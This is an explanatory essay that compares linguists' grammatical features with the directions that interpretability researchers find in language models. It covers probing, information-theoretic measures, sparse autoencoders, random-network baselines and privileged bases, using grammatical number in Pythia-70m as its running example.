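# Symbolic and neural features: are linguistic properties information carried by directions in a language model?

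## What do linguists and interpretability researchers each mean by a "feature"?

Linguists use "feature" to mean a property that they assign to a sound, word or phrase when they describe a language. For example, a noun can be plural, a verb can be in the past tense, and a consonant can be voiced. Researchers who look inside neural networks usually use the word to mean a direction in the space of numbers that a network computes. Both uses appear in research on language models, the networks behind chatbots, which learn a good deal of grammar as they learn to predict the next piece of a text. A researcher who reports a "plural feature" in such a model may mean the grammatical property, the direction, or both.

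Linguists' features and interpretability researchers' features seem to have little in common. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) traces symbolic theories of language back to Pāṇini, around 500 BCE, and contrasts them with the continuous vectors of neural networks, which seem different in kind but do very well at language. One way to relate the two is to treat the linguistic property as information and the direction as the signal that carries it. The phrases "the man is" and "the men are" illustrate both.

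### The pair in a grammar

A linguist describes the difference with attributes and values. Both nouns have the attribute number, with the value singular for *man* and plural for *men*. The verbs have it too, with the value singular for *is* and plural for *are*. The University of Surrey's *Grammatical Features Inventory* (2008) treats features as the elements that make up words and other linguistic units, and gives number, person and tense as examples.

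Linguists posit the number attribute to explain agreement. English speakers accept "the man is" and "the men are" and reject "the man are" and "the men is". A list of the acceptable combinations would have to pair every noun with every verb. One rule, that a subject and its verb must have the same value for number, covers them all, even though *men*, *dogs* and *sheep* form their plurals in three different ways. In *Typology of grammatical features*, Kibort calls a feature morphosyntactic when it takes part in agreement or in government (a verb or preposition requiring a particular form of its noun). Number, gender and person are typical cases. Tense in many familiar languages is not morphosyntactic, since it marks a regular difference in meaning that no other word has to match.

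Adger and Harbour describe an early account of how a feature's value gets from one word to another. In 1966 the linguist Paul Postal proposed that in the Spanish *unos alumnos* ("some students") the noun starts out with an affix that holds masculine gender and plural number, and an obligatory rule then copies the affix onto the determiner. Later theories dropped this machinery, and they differ about what kind of object a feature is. *Features in Minimalist Syntax* (Adger and Svenonius, 2010) begins by contrasting minimalist grammar, the line of work that comes from Chomsky, with unification-based grammar. In a unification grammar, number = plural is a condition on descriptions. The subject's description must combine without a clash with the one the verb requires. In minimalist syntax, features are items inside words, and syntactic operations act on them.

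Linguists also disagree about whether the singular has a feature of its own. In a binary analysis, *men* is [+plural] and *man* is [−plural], whereas in a privative analysis, *men* is [plural] and *man* has no corresponding feature. In *Privativity in Syntax*, Preminger (2017) defends the privative view for the singular, the third person and the nominative case. He argues that each is the absence of a valued feature, although textbooks list it as one value among several.

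Both analyses predict the verb in "the man is". The binary grammar selects *is* because the subject is singular, while the privative grammar uses *is* whenever it finds no plural feature. The analyses differ when the subject has no number, as in "that the men left is surprising", whose subject is a whole clause. The privative grammar already predicts the singular verb here, but the binary grammar needs either a default rule or a decision that clauses are singular. This example doesn't show that the privative analysis is better for every feature or every language. Cowper and Hall point out in *Reductiō ad discrīmen* that some theories use both privative and binary features. A language with a dual (a form for exactly two) needs a third value or a second feature under either analysis.

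Grammatical number also doesn't always match how many things there are. It originates in quantity, and Kibort and Corbett, in *Number*, define it as a category that encodes quantification over entities or events. But "scissors" takes *are* even when there is only one pair. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, gives the example of "a group of students", which allows both *is* and *are* because a singular noun denotes a plurality. Agreement is among the most discrete parts of language, but even it has borderline cases.

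### The pair in a network

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) traces step by step how Pythia-70m, a small open language model, processes such phrases. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are frequent words or fragments of rarer ones. It has 50,304 tokens, each with an arbitrary number; "The" is 510 and " man" is 637. These numbers carry no grammatical information. *Go* is token 564 and *goes* is token 4566, so the network's input doesn't divide *goes* into a stem and a suffix, and the network has to learn the connection between the two words, much as a child learns the one between *is* and *are*.

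Each token number picks out a row in a table, a list of 512 numbers. This is the token's first activation vector. The model then passes it through six layers. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in material from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both add their output to what is already there. For token $j$ at layer $\ell$,

$$r_j^{\ell} = r_j^{\ell-1} + O_j^{\ell} + m_j^{\ell},$$

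where $O$ comes from attention and $m$ from the MLP. The running sum $r$ is the residual stream. Every token has its own, and attention is the only place where anything crosses from one to another.

At the end, the model compares the last token's vector with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. A high dot product gives the token a high probability. Write $u_{is}$ and $u_{are}$ for the stored vectors of the two verbs and $r$ for the last vector after a final rescaling. Then

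$$\ln \frac{P(\text{is})}{P(\text{are})} = r \cdot (u_{is} - u_{are}).$$

So the model's preference between the two verbs depends only on how far $r$ extends along one fixed direction. That direction reflects more than number, because *is* and *are* also help form the progressive ("is walking"). Solinsky and Pakhomov had to combine 367 verb pairs to measure a preference for singular verbs as such.

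A toy case with three numbers instead of 512 shows what it means to read a property off a direction. If the vector for *man* is (1, −0.5, 2) and the vector for *men* is (2.2, 1.1, 2), their dot products with the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) are 0.2 and 2.2, and a threshold of 1 separates the two words. The direction is a choice of weights, and we read the plural from the weighted sum of the positions rather than from a single position that is "the plural number".

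The last token of "the men" is the noun, but the last token of "the men in the park" is *park*, so attention has to move whatever distinguishes *men* from *man* to that token. Solinsky and Pakhomov describe this as copying features from one token to another, which is surprisingly close to Postal's affix rule from sixty years earlier.

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property, such as singular or plural, from activation vectors. A linear probe computes $Wh + b$, where $h$ is the activation vector and the weights $W$ and offset $b$ are learned from labelled examples. For two classes, this amounts to a dot product and a threshold. If a probe succeeds, the property can be recovered from the vector.

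An intervention is a change to an activation vector, made to see how the output changes. Boleda describes a 2019 experiment in which Bau and colleagues altered a single neuron (one position in the vector) in a translation system at the English word *supported*. The French translation changed from the past tense *a appuyé* to the present tense *appuie*.

Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more neural features than they have dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$ (Bereska and Gavves, 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*). Because these directions overlap slightly, a reading along one picks up a little of the others.

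A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions drawn from a large learned set, the dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the result as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $b$ is a constant offset, each $d_i$ is a direction of length one, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that direction is present. The strengths are never negative, and most are zero. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons and focused on a dictionary with 4,096 latents.

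### The linear representation hypothesis

Behind much of this work stands one assumption about how vectors encode concepts. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, state it at two levels. At the level of concepts, the network's state encodes a set $\{C_1, \dots, C_n\}$. At the level of vectors, every concept has its own vector, $c_i = \mathrm{emb}(C_i)$, and the state is their sum:

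$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i.$$

Applied to the example, the vector for *men* would be a vector for noun, plus one for human, plus one for plural, plus whatever else the model registers about the word. Suppose a researcher now reads plural by taking the dot product of this sum with the plural vector $p$. The result is

$$p \cdot h = p \cdot p + \sum_{C_i \neq \text{plural}} p \cdot c_i.$$

The first term is the signal, and the second is the interference from everything else in the sum. The interference is zero if all the other vectors are at right angles to $p$. Under superposition, it stays small as long as few concepts are present at once and their vectors are nearly at right angles to $p$.

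The formula also lets us express the linguists' disagreement about the singular in terms of vectors. If we assume for simplicity that *man* and *men* differ only in number, subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *men* gives the plural vector minus the singular vector under a binary scheme, and the plural vector alone under a privative one. Either way the result is a single vector, which does not by itself reveal which scheme produced it. Telling them apart requires an independent way to identify the absence of a feature. The non-negative strengths of a sparse autoencoder supply a candidate, and Solinsky and Pakhomov rely partly on this when they conclude that number is mostly privative in Pythia-70m.

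The hypothesis is stronger than people sometimes realize. In *The features a model thinks in do not need to form a basis*, Lucius Bushnaq separates three assumptions: that a feature's value is a single number, that a dot product approximately recovers that number, and that the whole activation vector is the sum of all the features, each multiplied by its value. A probe that finds grammatical number in the vectors for *man* and *men* supports the dot-product assumption, but doesn't show whether the rest of the vector is also a sum of features.

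### One word for two things

Interpretability researchers use "feature" for both a property of the text and the direction that represents it, sometimes within a page. Bricken and colleagues introduce superposition as the case where a network represents more "features" of the data than it has neurons, using a different combination of neurons for each feature. Here a feature is a property of the text, which the network represents with a direction. A little later, they apply the word to the directions in activation space themselves: "We call these directions features".

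Bereska and Gavves define features as the fundamental units of neural network representations, which makes them parts of the network. They also report the older machine learning usage, where a feature is an attribute of the input, and suggest thinking of features as any measurable property of a phenomenon. They state the superposition hypothesis as the claim that networks "represent more features than they have neurons", but it is odd to say that a network represents features if features are the units that do the representing.

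Context usually shows which sense of "feature" is meant, but the difference matters when counting features. A linguist would count one feature for plural nouns in Pythia-70m, the property plural. An interpretability researcher could count eight, because on one of their sets of test sentences Solinsky and Pakhomov list eight dictionary directions in the model's embedding table that respond to plural nouns and influence the verb.

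In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) follow an earlier paper by Williams in tracing the confusion to a failure to separate the vehicle of a representation from its content. Both terms are standard in philosophy of mind. The vehicle is the internal item that does the representing. Other parts of the network read it, and changing it changes the output. The content is what the vehicle represents, a condition outside the system that matters for the task. In a written word, for example, the ink is the vehicle and the meaning is the content, which has no colour or position on the page.

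Distinguishing content from vehicle also separates two research questions. The first is which contents a model represents, for instance whether it represents anything about the world or only the distribution of words. The second is whether the vehicles are single neurons, directions that cut across neurons, or something else. Zhang and McCoy divide the field in nearly the same way, into which concepts a model encodes and what geometry encodes them. The field made this division before it used the terms "content" and "vehicle". *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, includes a table that sorts earlier studies by network component, such as hidden activations or word embeddings, and by linguistic property, such as phonemes or morphological features.

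For language, "symbolic feature" can mean a discrete property in a linguistic description, such as number = plural, and "neural feature" can mean the structure in the activations, usually a direction, that is thought to represent a property. A carrier is whatever in the activations holds the information, whether a neuron, a direction, a subspace of several dimensions, or a curve. Solinsky and Pakhomov use "symbol" as another name for a sparse autoencoder's feature, so their symbols are vectors and count as neural features.

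The mapping onto vehicle and content is not quite exact. The content of a plural direction might be that the word is grammatically plural, or that it refers to more than one thing. Both are true of *men*, but *scissors* is grammatically plural even when it refers to a single object. Experimenters have to find out which of the two a given direction tracks.

### The thesis and its three claims

The proposal is that the linguistic property is information and the direction is the signal that carries it. Solinsky and Pakhomov draw their diagrams this way, writing the symbols alongside the line for each vector "as if they were messages being passed down a wire". This picture combines three claims that can be true or false separately.

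**A linguistic property is a different kind of thing from the direction that carries it.** Plural is a value in English grammar, while a direction in Pythia-70m is a list of 512 numbers. The best argument for distinguishing them is that the direction can change while the property stays the same. Solinsky and Pakhomov describe a made-up three-dimensional network that encodes noun as (1, 0, 0), singular as (0, 1, 0) and animal as (0, 0, 1). In a purely linear system, one can change the coordinates so that these vectors become (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1), and adjust the weights to match, without changing the outputs or the grammar. They expect something similar inside a single trained model, where singular may have one vector before a matrix multiplication and quite a different one after it.

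**The carriers are basis vectors.** A basis is a set of independent vectors that can be combined to build every vector in the space in exactly one way, so every basis of a 512-dimensional space has exactly 512 members. If the carriers formed a basis, there would be only one way to describe each activation vector in terms of properties. Bricken and colleagues use a dictionary of 4,096 latents for 512 neurons, which is too many for a basis. They call the dictionary "overcomplete". It can express a given vector in infinitely many ways, and training favours those that use few latents. Someone can therefore hold that properties and carriers differ in kind and still reject the claim that the carriers are basis vectors, on the grounds that there are too many carriers, that there are too few to add up to the whole vector, or that they are not single directions.

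**"Carrying information" is the right relation between them.** In the statistical sense, a vector carries information about number if knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about whether the word is singular or plural. This standard is very easy to meet. Token ID 637 meets it, because it belongs to *man* and never to *men*. So do the vectors in an untrained network, which are random but differ from word to word. Williams and colleagues use a stricter notion of representation, in which something represents a content only if it has the function of encoding that content and drives appropriate behaviour by doing so. The difference matters in practice, because Solinsky and Pakhomov found that in Pythia-70m, more features mark plural nouns than affect the verb when altered.

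## When does a direction carry a linguistic property, and when does the model use it?

We can use information theory to measure how much knowing a model's activation along a direction reduces uncertainty about whether a word is singular or plural. But even a large reduction doesn't show that the model uses the direction, and we need a different kind of evidence to show that it does.

### Measuring information in bits

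The unit of measurement is the bit, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If the nouns in a test set are singular or plural with equal probability, someone who has to guess a noun's number lacks exactly one bit. The general formula for this uncertainty, or entropy, is

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t),$$

where $T$ is the property and $t$ runs over its values. The mutual information between $T$ and a reading $R$ is the average drop in entropy for someone who learns the reading:

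$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Suppose a researcher reads number by setting a threshold on one direction. The reading is correct 90% of the time and errs equally often on singulars and plurals. After a "plural" reading, the noun is plural with probability 0.9, so the remaining uncertainty is

$$H(0.1) = -0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

The reading therefore carries $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits, so almost half of the original uncertainty remains even though nine out of ten answers are right.

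Accuracy can mislead in other ways. If 90% of the nouns were singular, a classifier that always answered "singular" would also be right 90% of the time but carry no information. In the balanced test set, a threshold that gave the wrong answer 90% of the time would still carry 0.53 bits, because anyone who knew about the errors could reverse its answers.

The activation vector may hold more than the 0.53 bits that this threshold recovers. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, propose that probing should be understood as an attempt to estimate the mutual information between the vectors and a linguistic property. A probe assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its average loss $H_q(T \mid R)$ can't be lower than the true remaining uncertainty. This gives a lower bound:

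$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

A better probe brings the bound closer to the true value, so Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. This contradicts the common advice to keep probes simple.

### Why the presence of information shows little

The data processing inequality is a theorem that computation can't add information. For any function $f$,

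$$I(T; f(X)) \leq I(T; X).$$

A trained model computes its activation vectors from the input text, so the vectors can't hold more information about number than the text does.

Pimentel and colleagues prove a stronger result for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. If no two sentences ever produce the same vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence itself, because one could in principle recover the sentence from them. This assumption is mild, although it ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Under it, BERT's vectors contain information about grammatical number if and only if English sentences do.

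They then estimated how much a word's context adds by comparing BERT's vectors with fastText vectors, which depend on the word alone. For English part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on), the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. The probe on BERT reduced this to 0.23 bits and the probe on fastText to 0.39, so BERT's advantage was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT was ahead in only five of eleven languages, and in Basque and several others it was slightly behind. Its vectors can't truly contain less information than fastText's, because the word can in theory be recovered from them. BERT fell behind because the probes, trained on limited data, didn't extract all the information in the vectors. On labels for grammatical relations, such as subject and object, BERT was ahead in all eleven languages, but by 12% at most.

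These results suggest that ease of extraction matters more than the total amount of information. Pimentel and colleagues say so too, but they do not try to measure ease of extraction.

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), gives a measure of information that accounts for how easily the information can be extracted. They point out that standard information theory assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Encrypted messages have high mutual information with the sender's plans, because unlimited computation would break the cipher, but they are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them.

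Their definition restricts the reader to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods, such as all linear probes. The usable information that $X$ provides about $Y$ is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X).$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average loss that any method in $\mathcal V$ achieves given $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest average loss without $X$. If $\mathcal V$ includes every possible method, the result is ordinary mutual information.

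A vector can carry information that a linear probe can't use. Suppose a network encodes plural nouns as (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and singular nouns as (1, −1) or (−1, 1), with all four vectors equally likely. The vectors carry one full bit about number, since matching signs mean plural. But no straight line separates the plurals from the singulars, and the linear probe with the lowest loss gives each answer a probability of 50% for every noun, so the linearly usable information is zero. If the next layer multiplies the two coordinates, the product is 1 for plurals and −1 for singulars, and a linear probe on the product recovers the full bit.

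The multiplication doesn't violate the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such a step makes existing information more usable without creating new information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the measure of usable information to compare networks, and notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

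When researchers say that a direction carries grammatical number, they mean that a linear reader can recover number from it. Linear readers are a reasonable choice because the parts of a transformer layer begin by multiplying the vectors they receive by matrices, but choosing them still makes an assumption about how the rest of the model works. How well a linear reader can recover number stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, so it can't show that one basis is the right one.

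### Control tasks and current practice

A powerful probe may also learn the answers from its training examples without using any grammatical structure in the vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label. In a version for number, *man* and *men* might both get "plural" and *dog* might get "singular". A probe can do well on this control task only by identifying each word and memorizing its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

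They probed the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, for 45 part-of-speech tags. The accuracies on the real task were nearly identical, but the control accuracies were not:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe could memorize almost anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo organizes parts of speech. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may do slightly better on the first layer because word identity is easier to recover there.

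Pimentel and colleagues objected that selectivity penalizes memorization, even though speakers also have to memorize words. They also noted that a control task removes ambiguity, because *love* can be a noun or a verb in English but gets only one random label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look unselective although a different test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. This seems right, because a vector that identifies the word contains what the probe needs to look up the word's random label. The two positions are closer than they look, however, because *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that randomizing the labels, as Hewitt and Liang did, is equivalent to randomizing the vectors in the framework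 of Pimentel and colleagues.

Control tasks are now a routine precaution. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the original recipe for part-of-speech tags. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to check for a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether copying a vector from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often at earlier positions, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among vectors at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

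Researchers have become more cautious about what they conclude from a successful probe. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, credit the probing work of 2016 to 2019 with a rich catalogue of the information in model activations, but urge care about what its presence implies. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, classify a successful probe as evidence of association. It supports the claim that a property can be decoded from a layer, but not the claim that the model represents it there, and a causal claim needs an intervention.

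### Interpretable latents in random networks

Sparse autoencoders seem to avoid the problem with probes, because researchers train them without grammatical labels. If a latent turns out to respond to plural nouns, it is tempting to conclude that the model learned the category. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether interpretable latents are good evidence of learning. They trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of Pythia models, with sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

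- the normal trained model;
- the model at its random starting point, before any training;
- a copy with all weights replaced by random numbers of matching mean and variance;
- a similar copy that kept the trained tables for converting tokens to vectors and back;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise for every token, so that a word had a different starting vector each time it appeared.

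Each autoencoder was trained on 100 million tokens of text and had 64 times as many latents as the model had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. Heap and colleagues then sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. A large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a description of each latent based on examples of text that activated it. It then judged, using only the description, whether the tokens marked in other examples activated the latent.

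In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained version, but the gap was narrower in larger models.

The examples help to explain this. One latent from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to the word *papers*. An untrained network gives every occurrence of *papers* the same starting vector, so a latent can easily pick the word out, and such a latent is easy to describe. Random layers needn't destroy this structure. If a vector is a sum of a few directions, $x = \sum_i z_i d_i$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

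$$Wx = \sum_i z_i (W d_i),$$

which is a sum with the same few strengths and new directions. In toy experiments, random networks with nonlinear steps sometimes even made their inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains the results for language models.

The trained and random models did differ on one measure, the variety of tokens each latent responded to. In the trained model, this variety was greater in later layers, whereas latents in the random versions still responded mainly to one token or a few. Some of the trained model's latents responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

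A latent for the plural word *papers* is not a latent for plural. Better evidence that a model learned the category would be a latent that responds to *men*, *dogs* and *papers* but not to their singulars, and that has no counterpart in a randomized copy of the model. The copy should have random token vectors too, since trained ones may already group plural nouns together. Heap and colleagues' result shows that a high average interpretability score is weak evidence of learning unless it comes with a random baseline. They don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing real in trained models, and they note that Bricken and colleagues' descriptions did separate a trained one-layer model from a random one.

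### Signals with and without receivers

Calling a direction a "signal" can mean two different things. The philosopher Fred Dretske, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), treats information as part of the world, whether or not anyone interprets it. A signal carries the information that a noun is plural if the probability that the noun is plural is exactly 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given only what the receiver already knows. By this standard, the threshold with 90% accuracy never carries the information that a noun is plural, although it carries 0.53 bits about number.

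*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) illustrates natural information with tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age, whether or not anyone counts them, because the two vary together in a lawful way. Dretske distinguishes natural information from representation, which requires a state to play a role in a system's processing because of its content.

In *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms starts from David Lewis's game between a sender and a receiver. The sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act, and both benefit if the act suits the state. The signals mean nothing at first, but they acquire meaning as the players' habits adjust to each other through evolution or learning.

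Skyrms measures a signal's content by how much it changes the probability of each state. In the example above, a "plural" reading raises the probability of plural from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers that of singular from 0.5 to 0.1. On a logarithmic scale the changes are

$$\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5} \approx 0.85 \quad\text{and}\quad \log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx -2.32.$$

The two values, weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, add up to 0.53 bits, the same as before. This matches Shannon's result, but the game also requires a receiver whose behaviour depends on the signal.

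In a transformer, the earlier layers could be the sender and the later layers the receiver, with training in the place of evolution. Which parts of the model act as a receiver for a given direction is then an empirical question. The directions in Pythia-70m that mark plural nouns without affecting the verb carry information about number, but they aren't signals to whatever part of the model produces the verb. Another part might still use them. *Use and usability* (2026) makes a similar point about brains, that information a hypothetical decoder could read doesn't help explain behaviour if it never reaches the rest of the system.

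### Harding's conditions, applied to plural

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns ideas like these into three testable conditions. A set of activation vectors represents a property if the vectors carry information about it, the model uses that information for its task, and a vector could misrepresent the property. Harding intends the conditions as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition.

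To test whether a model's vectors carry information about a linguistic property, researchers can check whether a probe predicts the property from those vectors on new inputs. For plural, a researcher could collect vectors from the last token before the verb, train a probe to predict the subject's number, and test it on sentences with different nouns. The information belongs to the whole set of vectors rather than to any single one, because mutual information depends on how two quantities vary together.

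We can test whether a model uses information about number by removing that information, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Harding discusses a referee's example in which a model has to continue "the man with the children". Before the intervention, the model gives 99% to *is* and 1% to *are*. If it was using the number information, its preference should move towards 50% for each. A shift to 99% for *was* could also make the prediction worse, but would not be evidence that the model had used number.

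Removing only number is hard. An intervention might also damage the information about which noun is the subject, which could also make the model assign similar probabilities to *is* and *are*. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give roughly the same outputs as before, and that probes for number become less certain. The second requirement applies to every probe that might resemble how the model itself extracts number. No one can check them all, so Harding suggests training several and comparing the intervention with random changes of the same size. Experiments on number vary in how closely they meet these requirements.

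**Misrepresentation.** This test needs a sentence that the model gets wrong. Suppose the model continues "the man with the children" with *are*, and the probes classify the subject as plural. The researcher changes the vector until the probes classify the subject as singular, again without disturbing other properties. If the probability of *is* rises, Harding would say that the original vector misrepresented the subject's number. The probes must classify the subject as plural beforehand, because a push towards singular might raise the probability of *is* even if the original mistake came from somewhere else.

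*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts conditions close to information and use but rejects the last condition, misrepresentation. It argues that building a particular task into the definition makes claims about representation less general, and that representation and misrepresentation don't explain success and failure on their own. Harding would presumably reply that researchers often want to explain a model's mistakes, and that "it took the subject to be plural" explains a mistake only if a vector can be wrong.

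### Why information alone has trouble with error

Mutual information doesn't distinguish being right from being wrong. A threshold that is right 90% of the time carries the same 0.53 bits as one that is wrong 90% of the time. Dretske's definition excludes error differently, because a signal that sometimes occurs with singular nouns doesn't carry the information that the noun is plural. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) contrasts information, which is always true, with representations, which may be false.

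Suppose a direction gives a high reading for plural subjects, and also after "the man with the children", which is singular. We could call the second reading an error about the subject, or we could say the direction carries the information that the subject is plural *or* a plural noun is nearby, which makes the reading correct. We can turn any apparent mistake into a success by describing the content more broadly. Skyrms can call a signal misleading when it raises the probability of a false state. But if the signal's content is "plural with probability 0.9", we should expect an occasional singular subject.

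Dretske's solution was to fix a state's content during a learning period, so that the state represents whatever it indicated then, and later departures are errors. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* identifies the learning period as where his account runs into difficulty. The difficulty is easy to see in language models, because they make mistakes throughout training, and no part of training links the direction to plural subjects alone.

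The usual remedy is to bring in a task or a function, as Williams and colleagues do when they define representations by what they are for. We then have to decide which function a direction has. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that whether a representation is wrong should be judged by the system's own standards, and that by those standards a language model may be predicting the next token well. People sometimes write "the man with the children are". A plural reading there is a mistake if the direction's function is to track the subject's number, but it may be correct if the function is to help predict what people write.

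## Are the carriers really basis vectors?

A 512-dimensional space has infinitely many bases, so calling the carriers basis vectors leaves open which basis a network uses. A two-dimensional example is enough to show how a change of basis can spread a property over more than one coordinate.

### Rotating a pair of properties

Suppose the verbs *is*, *are*, *was* and *were* are equally likely. Let $n$ be +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and let $t$ be +1 for past and −1 for present. A network could put number on its first coordinate and tense on its second, so that each verb has the vector $x = (n, t)$. The first coordinate then carries one bit of information about number and none about tense.

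Now rotate every vector by 45 degrees:

$$y = \left(\frac{n-t}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{n+t}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

| Verb | Original vector | Rotated vector |
|---|---|---|
| *is* | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |
| *are* | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| *was* | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| *were* | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

After the rotation, a first coordinate of 1.41 can only mean *are*, and −1.41 can only mean *was*, so either value settles the number. In the other half of cases the coordinate is 0, which fits both *is* and *were* and leaves a full bit of uncertainty. The first coordinate therefore carries

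$$I(n; y_1) = 1 - \left(\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1\right) = 0.5 \text{ bits}.$$

The second coordinate also carries 0.5 bits about number. The pair still carries the full bit, because $n = (y_1 + y_2)/\sqrt2$.

The next layer can compensate for the rotation. Suppose it multiplies $x$ by a matrix $W$, and let $R$ be the rotation matrix. If we replace $W$ with $WR^{\top}$, the result is the same as before:

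$$(WR^{\top})(Rx) = Wx.$$

As long as only matrices act on the vectors, no test of the outputs can tell the two versions apart.

This changes when a network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. A common one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. It turns the original vectors into (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which are still all different. But it turns the rotated vectors for both *is* and *was* into (0, 0), so the tense of singular verbs is lost. A layer has a privileged basis when something about the network favours particular axes in this way. The multilayer perceptrons in a transformer apply such a function to their inner neurons, which is a reason to examine those neurons one by one.

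What carries a property could therefore be any of the following:

- a single neuron, meaning one coordinate of the vector (the axes of all the coordinates together make up the standard basis);
- a single direction, which usually mixes many coordinates;
- a subspace of several dimensions, where the property's value is a point rather than one number;
- a curve inside such a subspace, where the value is a position along the curve.

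### Do the coordinate axes matter?

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) note in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that every part of a transformer reads from and writes to the residual stream through a matrix. By the argument above, the stream's coordinates should have no special meaning. Yet Tim Dettmers had found coordinates in large models with values up to 20 times larger than any others. A large value along a random direction would show up in all $d$ coordinates, at about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size in each, so outliers in only a few coordinates mean that something makes the axes differ from other directions.

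Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280 in a typical layer of their own 200-million-parameter model. As a more general test, they measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are common. If a model stores its features along random directions, its coordinates should follow a bell curve. The model's kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they measured the same vectors in randomly rotated coordinates.

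They then rotated the whole model at random and adjusted every matrix to match. The test loss, about 3.02, changed much less than it does between models trained from different random weights. They also trained new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers, including one with a separate rotation for every read and every write. These models learned as well as the ordinary one, and the outliers disappeared from their residual streams. A transformer evidently doesn't need special axes in the residual stream, even though ordinary training produces them.

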